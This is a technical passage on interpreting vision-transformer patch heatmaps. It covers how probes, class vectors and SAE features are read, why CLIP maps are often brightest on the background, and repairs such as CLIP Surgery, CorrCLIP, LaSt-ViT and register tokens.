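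A probe's direction can also vary while its accuracy stays high. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, rotated a trained concept activation vector and found that its classification loss stayed fairly low over a considerable angle. In the dog-and-grass example, (1, 2) and (1, 1) both classify every training patch correctly, but a classifier that maximises the gap between the two groups would choose (1, 1). With that direction, the dog and the new grass both have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so changing only the fitting method changes the map.

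Walker's alternative pairs examples from either side of the boundary between two concepts and fits one vector to the differences within the pairs. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a step along this vector almost always raised the target digit's score more than a step along the concept activation vector did. This comparison tested the vectors' influence on the output but not their alignment.

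A tilted vector also affects tests of which features a model uses. The best-known test, TCAV, counts how often a small step along the vector would raise a class's score. Stevens and colleagues object that it shows only correlation, which is a little harsh because TCAV does measure how the output responds to a step. But if the vector is a tilted probe, the step adds grass as well as dog, and the response may come from the grass.

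### The classifier's own class vectors

A model trained on labels already has a weight vector for each class in its final layer, which turns the CLS token into class scores. Researchers can apply that layer to patch tokens without further training. Language-model researchers call the equivalent technique the logit lens. A logit is a score before the softmax turns it into a probability.

In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, Joseph applied the final layer to every patch of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The cat patches came out as "cat" and the toilet patches as "toilet". This gave a rough segmentation, although nobody had trained the model to segment images, and other photographs produced similar maps. There were also mistakes, such as the centre of a green apple coming out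 as a bagel. In a layer-by-layer version, the cat came out as a dog before the ninth block and first came out as a cat before the tenth.

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) measured how often the correct class scored highest on a patch token, using five images per class from a dataset with outlines of the objects. In the last block of ViT-B/32, a Base model with 32-pixel patches, it did so on 60.73% of patch tokens. The figure was 67.04% with 16-pixel patches and 72.58% in the Large model. With 1,000 classes, chance is about 0.1%. These are strong results because, as Vilas and colleagues point out, training applies the final layer only to the CLS token.

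Location also mattered, though less than one might expect. In ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first on 71.91% of the patches that showed the object and 56.24% of those that did not. It also emerged in earlier blocks on the object patches. So the class vectors contain information about where the object is, but by the last block they also match more than half of the patches outside the object.

Two experiments by Vilas and colleagues help explain how the class gets into those surrounding patches. Blocking attention between patch tokens cut the overall rate from 60.73% to 0.12%, roughly chance, so a token can't build a class representation from its own patch alone. Blocking attention from the patch tokens to the CLS token changed nothing. They then deleted the object's patches from the input, and the correct class still scored highest on 38.68% of the remaining patches. Those tokens had no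 object to copy from, so the class vector must also match the surroundings in which the object usually appears.

These segmentations assign each patch to the class with the highest score, whereas a heatmap shows each patch's cosine with a single class. A patch may have a low cosine with "cat" and still be labeled cat because the other 999 classes score even lower. In another image, the patch with the highest cosine for "cat" may be labeled sofa. Adding the same vector u to every class vector shifts all the scores on patch x by u · x, which leaves the winning class and the probabilities unchanged but changes the cosines. The heatmap therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of u. Subtracting the average class vector from every class vector removes this ambiguity, and drawing the winning class alongside the heatmap shows whether a bright patch would be labeled as the class in question.

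Vilas and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each token position and layer. In some layers the probes identified the class more accurately than the class vectors did. But when the researchers removed tokens one group at a time, the probes' scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision. A gradient-based score did. It measures how much the CLS token's match with the class would improve if its attention to a given patch increased, rather than how well the patch itself aligns with the class vector. The experiment is a good reason to distrust probe maps as evidence of what the model uses, but it does not validate class-vector heatmaps for that purpose.

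### The two vectors of an SAE feature

An SAE feature comes with both kinds of vector: the decoder vector acts as the pattern and the encoder vector as the filter.

Encoder and decoder maps can differ a good deal if features overlap. Suppose two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A token that contains only the second feature has a cosine of 0.8 with the first feature's decoder vector, so the first feature's decoder map is bright on a patch where that feature is absent. An encoder vector of (1, −1.33) separates the two features by dot product, giving 1 for the first and 0 for the second. But its cosine is only 0.6 with a token that contains just the first feature, and 0.8 with a token of (0, −1), which contains neither. A cosine map made with the encoder vector can therefore be brighter where the feature is absent than where it is present.

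Most published SAE maps show feature activations rather than either cosine. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides a typical example, PatchSAE. This SAE has 49,152 features and reads the output of layer 11 of 12 in CLIP ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches. To draw a feature, the researchers multiply each image patch by the feature's activation on it. Patches where the feature is inactive turn black, and the others stay visible in proportion to their activation, as under a soft mask. For one input, a feature for yellow flowers leaves the flowers visible, and another picks out dogs with black, white and brown coats.

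Lim and colleagues score a whole image by counting the patches where the activation exceeds a small threshold. An image where the feature is weakly active on 60 patches therefore outranks one where it is strongly active on 10. Counting favours features and images with large, even areas, which biases the list of top images for a feature.

The researchers also tested whether the features matter to classification. CLIP classified 68.25% of ImageNet images correctly with its own layer 11 output and 64.82% with the SAE's reconstruction of it. Accuracy fell to 0.1% with every feature switched off. Switching off the features most often active for each class lowered accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number became large. This is good evidence that the features carry information CLIP uses. The experiment doesn't test the masks,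 because the researchers switched each feature off across the whole image and not on particular patches.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues labelled 6,600 SAE features by hand across the layers of three vision transformers. They found features much easier to interpret when the display included the most active patch as well as the whole image. One early feature responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fits within the patch grid, and not when it falls across several patches. Other features respond to position, such as a particular row or column, so their activation maps are bright in the same place whatever the image shows.

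### From ranked patches to an intervention

Stevens and colleagues use activation maps as the first step of an experiment. The user selects some patches, and the software sums each feature's activation over them and lists the features with the highest totals. For each listed feature, it shows the images that activate it most, and the user guesses from these what the feature stands for. The user then changes the feature's activation and checks whether the model's output changes as it should if the guess is right.

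The edit keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the activation of feature k on a token goes from z_k to z′_k, the researchers decode the changed list of activations and add back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, leaving

$$x' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\,d_k$$

where d_k is the decoder vector. The encoder determines how much of the feature there is to remove, and the decoder determines the direction in which the token moves.

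In one example, the wing of a blue jay activated a feature, and the images that activated it most showed blue feathers. Reducing the feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another example, the researchers suppressed a "sand" feature on every patch of a beach scene in DINOv2. The patch classifier then labelled the sandy areas as earth or water, while its labels for the rest of the image barely changed.

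The blue jay result supports the label "blue feathers" much better than a heatmap could. The sand result needs more careful interpretation, because the rest of the picture stayed the same partly as a result of how the edit works. If suppressing the feature means setting it to zero, the edit does nothing to patches where the feature was already inactive, so their labels could change only through attention in the one remaining layer. Stevens and colleagues give individual examples, and finding features that respond to editing still takes manual exploration.

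Replacing activations with cosines in any of these methods could change which patches come out on top. The two rankings are certain to agree, on patches where the feature is active, if three conditions hold:

- The researcher centres the tokens in the same way for both.
- All the centred tokens have the same length.
- The encoder and decoder vectors point in the same direction.

Stevens and colleagues prepare the tokens in a way that meets the first two conditions, leaving only the gap between the encoder and decoder vectors. PatchSAE's formula subtracts an offset but does not equalise token lengths, so a long token can have a high activation and a modest cosine. In SAEs that keep only the top k features on each token, as Kim and colleagues' do, rank interference can switch a feature off even on the patch with the highest cosine.

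### Correlated and opposite directions

Whether overlap between features is a practical problem depends on how the directions are arranged. In their dictionary of 32,000 DINOv2 features, Fel and colleagues found more strongly aligned pairs than among random vectors, and the features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than random vectors would occupy. The most efficient packing would instead spread the directions out and keep the largest overlaps small. The 100 features most important to a given task, such as segmentation or depth estimation, were more alike than randomly chosen ones. Those that mark object borders formed a visibly tight cluster.

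A decoder map for one border feature therefore tends to be bright wherever a related border feature is active. But features with similar directions do not reliably occur together. Across the dictionary, the correlation between the similarity of two features' directions and how often the features were active together was only 0.28. A second bright region may therefore be connected to the concept only by a similar vector.

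Some of this structure may come from the SAE rather than from DINOv2. Fel and colleagues note that training an SAE to minimise squared error favours placing more of its directions where the tokens vary most. A different SAE trained on the same model could divide that region differently and so produce different overlaps.

A few pairs of features in the dictionary point in almost exactly opposite directions. Many of these pairs represent contrasts, such as left and right, white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. Fel and colleagues warn that analyses based on cosine similarity can mistake the two features in a pair for unrelated ones, although they are opposite ends of one axis.

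This changes the meaning of a strongly negative score. Suppose the "white" direction is d and the "black" direction is −d. On an unclipped "white" map, black patches have a cosine near −1 with d and appear darkest, while patches with neither color have a cosine near 0 and fall in the middle of the scale. Clipping negative scores to zero makes the two kinds of patch look the same. An SAE's activations can't go below zero, so it uses separate features for white and black and keeps the two cases distinct.

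Opposite directions can also cancel. If a patch contains an amount p of white and an amount q of black, its token includes

$$p\,d + q\,(-d) = (p - q)\,d$$

A patch with equal amounts of both colours, such as part of a checked shirt, scores zero, the same as a patch with neither. No linear method can recover p and q separately from this axis. The model may represent the check through some other feature, but the "white" map won't show it.

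A negative cosine does not always indicate an opposite concept. Most features have no opposite, and on raw tokens a shared component that points away from d can make every patch's cosine negative. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can subtract a dataset mean, search the dictionary for a decoder vector close to −d, and check whether that feature is active on the darkest patches. If no such feature exists, a negative score shows only that the token points away from d, not what the patch contains.

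## How often the best-matching patch lies outside the object

A "dog" heatmap may be brightest on the lawn for several reasons, and only one of them is inverse focus. The term applies if the concept concerns an object visible in the image, but the highest scores lie on the background and the object's patches score lower than the background on average. If O is the set of patches on the object, B is the set on the background and s_i is the score of patch i, the last condition is

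$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} s_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} s_i < 0$$

Comparing the average scores of the object and the background distinguishes inverse focus from scattered noise. In a noisy map, a few isolated background patches may score highest even though the object scores higher on average. Reversing the sign of every score also helps, because it makes an inverted map pick out the object but leaves a noisy map noisy.

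A map that is bright on the background isn't inverted if the concept is "grass" or "beach". If an SAE feature labelled "dog" actually represents lawns, the map is right to highlight the grass, and the error is in the label.

### Text directions in CLIP

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, compared CLIP's final patch tokens with the text vectors for class names. The background matched the text better than the object did, in both convolutional and vision transformer versions of CLIP. In later papers, the group calls this "opposite visualization".

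Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A closer look at the explainability of Contrastive language-image pre-training*. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, computed Δ and averaged it over images and classes to get what they call the mean score contrast (mSC). The mSC was negative for all five CLIP models on all four datasets, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%.

They also report that reversing the maps raised the mean intersection over union (mIoU) for CLIP ViT-B/16 from 27.87% to 48.00% on a 50-class ImageNet dataset and from 9.74% to 26.12% on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. This measure divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the area that either covers. Reversing random noise would not produce gains like these.

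*TraceCLIP* measures how often the brightest patch misses the object in COCO images, which an average contrast doesn't show. With the object's category as the text, the brightest patch fell outside the object's box 80.1% of the time in ViT-B/16 and 86.0% in ViT-L/14.

Many COCO objects are small, however, so even a random patch would usually miss them. The value vectors from the last block of ViT-B/16 scored the same inside and outside the box on average, and their top patch landed inside 21.8% of the time, barely more than the final patch tokens' 19.9%. The final patch tokens' average score is better evidence of inversion. It was 0.042 lower inside the box than outside in ViT-B/16 and 0.048 lower in ViT-L/14.

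Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, found a similar pattern with descriptions of particular objects, such as "the player wearing green cleats". They ranked the 576 patches of each image by similarity to the text. Patches that were mostly covered by the described object clustered near the bottom of the ranking. These patches also ranked low by similarity to the CLS token, though not quite as low. Keeping the lowest-ranked patches worked well for shortening the input of a model that outlines objects from a description. *AnchorPrune* also reverses CLIP's scores to select patches, but does not treat the reversed score as a calibrated measure of relevance.

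Not every text-based map of CLIP is inverted. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, used the vector of an individual word instead of the vector that summarises the whole text. They made maps for 25 versions of each image, including shifted copies, then realigned and averaged the maps. The brightest point fell on the object in 77.5% of cases on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. Using a word's vector may have prevented the inversion, or the averaging may have removed misleading peaks, but Khan and Lee did not test the two separately.

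### CLIP Surgery

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP Surgery for Better Explainability with Enhancement in Open-Vocabulary Tasks*, attribute the inversion to self-attention. They argue that the learned queries and keys link patches in unrelated regions, so object patches take in background content and background patches take in object content. They treat the scattered bright spots as a separate problem, which they attribute to components shared by the maps for different class texts.

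CLIP Surgery changes how the map is computed, without any retraining:

1. It replaces the queries and keys with value vectors, so that the attention weights become softmax(s·VVᵀ), where s is a scale. Each patch then attends mainly to itself and to patches with similar content.
2. It collects the outputs of these modified attention layers in a second path, which starts from the tokens at depth 7. The original path continues unchanged and supplies the input to each modified layer, so CLIP's normal predictions stay the same.
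3. It leaves the MLPs out of the second path, because their outputs were further from the text vector of the correct label than the attention outputs were.
4. It subtracts the component that the class texts share.

The final step multiplies each patch vector by each text vector component by component, averages the products over the classes and subtracts that average. Classes that match the whole image better get more weight. If x_i is a patch vector, t_c is the text vector for class c and the weights w_k sum to 1, the new score is

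$$S_{ic} = x_i \cdot t_c - \sum_k w_k\,(x_i \cdot t_k) = x_i \cdot \Big(t_c - \sum_k w_k t_k\Big)$$

This is the same as subtracting an average text vector from the feature direction. As with a classifier's class vectors, the subtraction changes the heatmaps but not which class scores highest on a patch.

The 2025 version tests the parts separately with ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context, a dataset with labels for both objects and backgrounds:

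| Version | mSC (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76 |
| Architecture changes only (steps 1–3) | 31.15 | 43.47 |
| Text subtraction only (step 4) | −18.20 | 15.86 |
| All four steps | 34.32 | 46.28 |

Averaged over the five models, the full method raised mIoU by 22 to 36 percentage points and mSC by 48 to 65, depending on the dataset. The architecture changes reversed the inversion. Subtracting the shared text component had no effect on the inversion by itself, but helped a little once those changes were in place.

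The repair could work even if the original attention did not cause the problem. To show that it did, Li and colleagues measured how much the highest-scoring patch attends to the object. But in an inverted map this patch often lies on the background, and a background patch would normally attend to other background patches. Its low attention to the object is therefore partly a result of how they chose the patch.

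*TraceCLIP* complicates the explanation further. It compares text with the vectors at successive points in CLIP's last block, after passing each through the same final normalisation and projection:

| Point in the last block of ViT-B/16 | Top patch in box (%) | Average inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens entering the block | 15.7 | −0.013 |
| Output of the original self-attention | 48.9 | +0.091 |
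| Attention output added to the incoming tokens | 19.2 | −0.043 |
| Final tokens, after the MLP | 19.9 | −0.042 |

The original attention's output favours the object, but the inversion returns when the model adds that output to what the tokens already contained. The sum has a lower contrast than either part, which is possible because cosine similarities don't add the way vectors do. The last MLP makes little difference, since giving every patch the same average MLP output lowered the final hit rate only from 19.9% to 18.1%.

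These measurements suggest that much of the trouble in the last block comes from content accumulated in earlier layers. CLIP Surgery's second path omits much of that content and also changes the attention, so either could explain its success. In one of its experiments, modifying only the last attention layer brought the mSC to 29.13%, which does point to attention. Modifying several layers without a second path gave an mSC of −7.73%, because each change disturbed the layers after it.

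### Patches that CLIP never matched to text

*Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) points out that CLIP's contrastive loss does not use the final patch tokens, so training does not penalise an object patch for matching its caption badly. This explains why the maps may be poor, but the lack of a penalty would more naturally produce weak or random scores than reversed ones.

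Lee and Choi offer a possible reason for the reversal. The error signal from a caption reaches each patch through the CLS token's attention, so patches that receive little attention get a weaker signal. They argue that this happens to object patches, which keep local detail, while other patches become more like the global summary. Their derivation is approximate. It explains why some patches might match a caption better than others, but to explain the reversal it must also assume that the CLS token attends less to the object.

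The gap between image and text vectors is another candidate. Even after training, images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space. To see how this could affect a map, write the text vector for class c as g + r_c, where g is common to all texts and r_c is specific to the class. The dot product with patch i is then

$$x_i \cdot t_c = x_i \cdot g + x_i \cdot r_c$$

When CLIP picks a caption for an image, the term with g is the same for every caption and cancels out, but in a heatmap it can differ from patch to patch, so it doesn't cancel. If background patches have a larger component along g than object patches do, the map for every class will be too bright on the background.

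Some evidence fits this account. Li and colleagues found that the map for an empty text closely resembled the maps for real labels. Lee and Choi found that the token summarising the text directs 68% of its attention to the start-of-text marker and only 14% to the words describing the object. Since every text begins with that marker, this attention pattern would tend to enlarge g.

But CLIP Surgery's last step exactly removes g, the common part of the texts, because the weights sum to 1. Applying that step alone left the maps just as inverted, so g can't be the main cause of the inversion, at least for the model and dataset in that experiment. It may still account for some of the noise that remains after the changes to the architecture.

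Li and colleagues (2022) attribute the inversion to pooling, the step that combines patches into one image vector. They froze CLIP and trained new projection layers with different pooling methods. The maps stayed inverted with average pooling and with attention pooling, which is a weighted average, but not with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each component over all the patches. Starting from the DINO image encoder, whose attention follows objects much better than CLIP's, did not help. The experiment shows that the pooling used in training can determine whether a map is inverted, but it does not show how averaging led to inversion in the original CLIP.

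### CorrCLIP and related repairs

Zhang, Liu and Tang tested harmful mixing more directly in *CorrCLIP*, a 2025 method for labelling every part of an image. When they restricted attention in CLIP's last layer so that patches could exchange information only with patches of the same class, labelling improved markedly. They then let in patches from other classes, a few per cent at a time, and accuracy fell as the share grew. Accuracy fell even when they admitted only the most similar patches from other classes.

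That experiment requires the correct classes in advance. In practice, CorrCLIP gets regions from Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines objects without naming them, and lets each patch attend only within its region. It takes the attention weights from DINO, because a region may still contain more than one class. It also adds features from CLIP's lower layers and a separate CLS token for each region, then gives every patch the most common label in its region.

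The paper compares CorrCLIP with earlier repairs, including MaskCLIP, ClearCLIP, SCLIP and ProxyCLIP. These are the average mIoU scores over eight benchmarks, all with ViT-B/16:

| Method | Main change | Average mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 10.1 |
| MaskCLIP | Removes the last self-attention | 27.9 |
| ClearCLIP | Matches queries with queries; drops the last MLP and residual connections | 38.1 |
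| SCLIP | Matches vectors of the same kind instead of queries with keys | 38.2 |
| ProxyCLIP | Uses a different vision model to guide attention | 42.3 |
| CorrCLIP | Limits attention to SAM regions, with weights from DINO | 51.0 |

Which patches exchange information seems to matter more than the exact weights. On one benchmark, the region limits alone raised mIoU from 53.6% to 68.1%. With the other components added, equal weights within each region scored 73.4%, compared with 74.2% for DINO's weights and 69.5% for CLIP's own query–key weights.

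These benchmarks assign each patch to its best-scoring class, so they don't measure inverse focus directly. The boundaries in CorrCLIP's results also come largely from SAM, so a clean outline is good evidence that CLIP can classify the region, but not that CLIP's own tokens locate its edges. *TraceCLIP* uses no outside models. It measures each patch's contribution to the CLS token and uses these contributions to guide attention between patches. In ViT-B/16, the patch with the largest contribution fell in the box 65.7% of the time.

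A better classifier doesn't necessarily give better patch maps. In one family of CLIP models that Zhang, Liu and Tang tested, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% for the Base model to 83.4% for the Huge model, while the average labelling score without any repair fell from 12.6% to 1.3%. With CorrCLIP's repair, the two models scored 49.5% and 50.6%, so the larger model still had usable local information that comparing its final patch tokens with text did not reveal.

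### The CLS token as the direction

Inverse focus also appears in the patch scores of Shi and colleagues, which don't involve text. They score each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the image's own CLS token. For convolutional networks, which have no CLS token, they use the average of the final feature map instead. Their Point-in-Box measure is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch falls inside the object's bounding box. They computed it on ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object.

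| Training | ResNet (convolutional) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 |
| DINO (images only) | 71.1 | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP (images and captions) | 53.9 | 39.8 |

The top patch therefore lies outside the box in more than half of the images for every vision transformer in the table. Adding register tokens slightly lowered the score for both models on which the researchers tried it.

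The comparison with ResNet is not entirely fair. A ResNet's global vector is the average of the same local vectors that the measure scores, while a CLS token is a separate vector with its own content. The CLS token also does not represent a single concept. In a label-trained model it should mostly represent the class, but a DINO model learns without labels, so its CLS token may legitimately describe the whole scene. This may be why the label-trained results look worse than those of Schaffer and colleagues, who mostly found higher scores on the object when they used the classifier's weights as the direction.

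### What chance would give

The probability that a random patch falls inside the box is about equal to the box's share of the image. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the object fills 35.8% of the image in the average category, so a random patch would fall inside the box roughly 36% of the time. That rate may be higher in Shi and colleagues' test, because an object that appears alone probably tends to be larger, and cropping the edges of an image would also increase the object's share.

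The vision transformers' scores of 39.8 to 45.3 are close to this level, so the top patch gives very little information about where the object is. The scores alone don't show a preference for the background.

Always choosing the centre of the image does far better. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) found that a click there lands in the object's box 83.9% of the time, and *Corner Cases* (2025) confirms that most ImageNet objects are in the centre. Even the best ResNet score, 71.1, is lower, and a model could reach it by favouring the middle of the image without locating the object. Testing on images with objects near the edges would rule out this explanation.

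Shi and colleagues have better evidence of inversion in the full distribution of patch scores for a label-trained ViT-B/16, where object patches cluster at the low end and background patches dominate the high end. This is compatible with a near-chance Point-in-Box score, which depends only on the highest-scoring patch. Suppose 70 of 196 patches are in the box, 69 of them score 0.2 and one scores 0.6, and every background patch scores 0.5. The image counts as a Point-in-Box success, but most of the map is inverted, because the average score is about 0.21 inside the box and 0.5 outside.

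Measures based on a single point also disagree in practice with measures based on the whole map. Khan and Lee report both the share of maps whose peak falls on the object and the share of total brightness that falls there. MaskCLIP scored 0.404 on the first measure, against 0.184 for the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, but only 0.140 against 0.315 on the second. The peak is enough for placing a single marker on the object, but a reader who looks at the whole heatmap also needs to know about the other patches.

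### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. A class label or caption describes the whole image and doesn't identify which patches matter. Most patches in a typical image show background, and self-attention can move information between any two patches. They propose that the model reaches a low training error through a shortcut, spreading information about the object into the many background tokens and building its summary from those.

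To test which pixels matter, they masked patches in order of their patch score. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy and in some cases raised it slightly. Masking 70% starting with the lowest-scoring cut accuracy by as much as 60%. The model therefore does not need the pixels in most of the patches that best match the CLS token.

This fits the idea that information about the object has moved into background tokens. It is evidence against the simpler idea that the model recognises objects by their backgrounds, because removing the background should then have lowered accuracy. But the model recomputes every token when the background is masked, so the experiment shows only that it doesn't need the pixels under the high-scoring tokens, not whether it was using those tokens in the original image.

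The researchers next enlarged the model's patches from 16 to 28 pixels, which raised Point-in-Box from 0.44 to 0.52 but lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%. They chose larger patches to reduce the share of background tokens, which fell by about 10%. This reduction also makes a random patch more likely to land on the object. Depending on whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points, the score expected by chance would rise by about 6 to 10 points, enough to account for most or all of the 8-point gain.

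Restricting attention to small windows avoids this problem because the number of patches stays the same. They tried it in a smaller model:

| Layers with windowed attention | Accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

This is stronger evidence that long-range attention contributes to the effect. The 9.7-point gain came with an 8.4-point drop in accuracy, but the drop is unlikely to explain the gain. As the ordinary ViT-B/16 trained, its accuracy rose steadily but its Point-in-Box score barely changed, from about 0.42 to 0.44.

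Shi and colleagues read that flat curve as a sign that object information spreads into the background from the start of training. But a model that has not yet learned anything should also score near chance. The curve shows that training did not make the top patch more likely to lie on the object, but it doesn't show whether or when information moved.

### LaSt-ViT

Their repair, LaSt-ViT, replaces the usual CLS token with an average over selected patches. It treats the components of each patch token as a signal, in the order in which the model stores them, and smooths that signal with a Fourier filter. Each component j of patch i then gets a stability score

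$$R_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{|\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

where x̂ is the smoothed token and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For every component, the model averages the K patches with the highest scores, and these averages form the new CLS token. The idea is that object patches change less under smoothing than background patches do.

Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for the label-trained transformer, from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO. (Elsewhere, the paper gives DINO's original score as 45.3.) Part of this gain may come from the design, because the new CLS token averages patch components and will tend to resemble the patches that supply most of them. The improvement on other tasks is therefore more convincing. When CLIP ViT-B/16 labelled image regions from text on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, its mIoU rose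 from 49.0% to 75.0%.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. The order of a token's components is arbitrary in an ordinary transformer, so smoothing across neighbouring components has no obvious meaning. A model trained with the filter could learn a useful order, however. The formula also favours large positive values, much as max pooling does.

In a separate test on CLIP-type models, plain max pooling raised the VOC score from 10.7% to 71.9%, compared with LaSt-ViT's best of 75.9%. Averaging all 196 patches gave only 13.5%. LaSt-ViT's main advantage over max pooling was in classification, where it scored 56.2% against 53.1%. Like the pooling experiment in Li and colleagues' 2022 paper, these results show that selecting strong patches instead of averaging all of them helps considerably to bring the scores back to the object. In both cases the benefit came from further training,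 so neither method can correct an existing model's heatmap without changing the model.

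## Background patches that carry information about the whole image

The lazy aggregation explanation depends on information about an object ending up in background tokens. There is direct evidence that something like this happens in a small group of those tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them while investigating why DINOv2 did badly at finding objects without labels, a task at which the older DINO did well. A few of DINOv2's patch tokens had vectors about ten times as long as the rest.

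### High-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues focused on DINOv2-g, the "giant" version with 40 layers. Most of its final patch tokens had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, which is about 6 of the 256 patches in a 224×224 image. The norms formed two distinct groups, so a cutoff separates the high-norm tokens from the ordinary ones.

To see where these tokens occur, the researchers compared each patch with its four neighbours just after the model had turned the pixels into vectors, before attention could mix them. High-norm tokens came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in uniform background. They were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs tend to show background. (In the published model they formed vertical stripes as well, which the researchers traced to the way the training code resized the position vectors.)

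Linear probes then tested what the tokens contain. For the classification tests, the probe received a single token from each image:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
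| Type of aircraft (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

A patch of empty sky does not show what type of aircraft is in the picture, so a token that identifies the type 79.1% of the time must have received the information from elsewhere. These tokens have also lost much of the information about their own position and pixels.

The gap is much smaller for ImageNet's broader classes, which ordinary tokens also predict well. Class information may therefore not be confined to the high-norm tokens, although some of the ordinary tokens lie on the object. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on the same model in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found a wider gap, 50.0% against 68.3%.

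Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn to detect patches that add little information and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. In DINOv2-g, these high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

### Register tokens

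If a model reuses background patches because it has nowhere else to store information, extra tokens should make this unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues therefore added extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image. It exchanges information with the other tokens through attention in every layer, and the model discards it at the end.

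The researchers trained new versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (which learns from class labels), each with four registers. The unusually long patch tokens disappeared from all three. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps, and four increased computation by less than 2%.

The spots had seriously hurt object discovery for DINOv2 and DeiT-III. With registers, the share of correctly located objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III. It fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The OpenCLIP test used value vectors from an attention layer, in which the high-norm patches did not stand out even without registers. Whether these patches spoil a map therefore depends partly on which of the model's vectors the map uses.

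Further probes showed that the registers took over the role of the high-norm tokens. In a model without registers, probes identified the type of aircraft 73.3% of the time from high-norm tokens and 15.5% from ordinary patch tokens. In a model with one register, they identified it 71.1% of the time from the register and 14.5% from patch tokens. Probes also predicted the position of ordinary tokens about equally well without registers (66.3%) and with four (65.8%). Registers thus fix the few patches that would have become outliers and leave the rest of the map mostly unchanged.

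### The neurons behind the outliers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the network these tokens get their large norms. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the patch tokens with the largest norms appeared after the MLP in layer 6, and in DINOv2-L they appeared after the MLP in layer 17. Fewer than 10 neurons in the OpenCLIP layer and fewer than 25 in the DINOv2 layer had consistently high activations on these tokens. Jiang and colleagues call these neurons register neurons.

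They tested the neurons' role by moving the outliers. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero on every other patch. The chosen patch became the outlier, and the vectors of the original outliers returned to ordinary lengths. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even at equally high activations.

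The method also works with a token outside the image. The researchers appended a vector of zeros to the input and moved the outliers there, which gave an existing model a register without retraining. On VOC 2007, this raised DINOv2-L's object discovery score from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% scored by a model trained with registers.

CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. In one experiment, moving the outliers onto the written words reduced this attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering the words with a plain colour (7.6%). Turning a patch into an outlier effectively removed its content from the model's later computation. A heatmap score on an outlier patch is therefore poor evidence about the pixels in that patch.

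OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 can classify ImageNet images just as accurately without the image-specific information stored in these outlier tokens. Switching off its register neurons lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when Jiang and colleagues gave each attention head one additional key vector and one additional value vector, both averaged over 1,000 images. These vectors were the same for every image, so they held no information about any particular one. The model still needed somewhere to direct attention, probably because attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight on some token.

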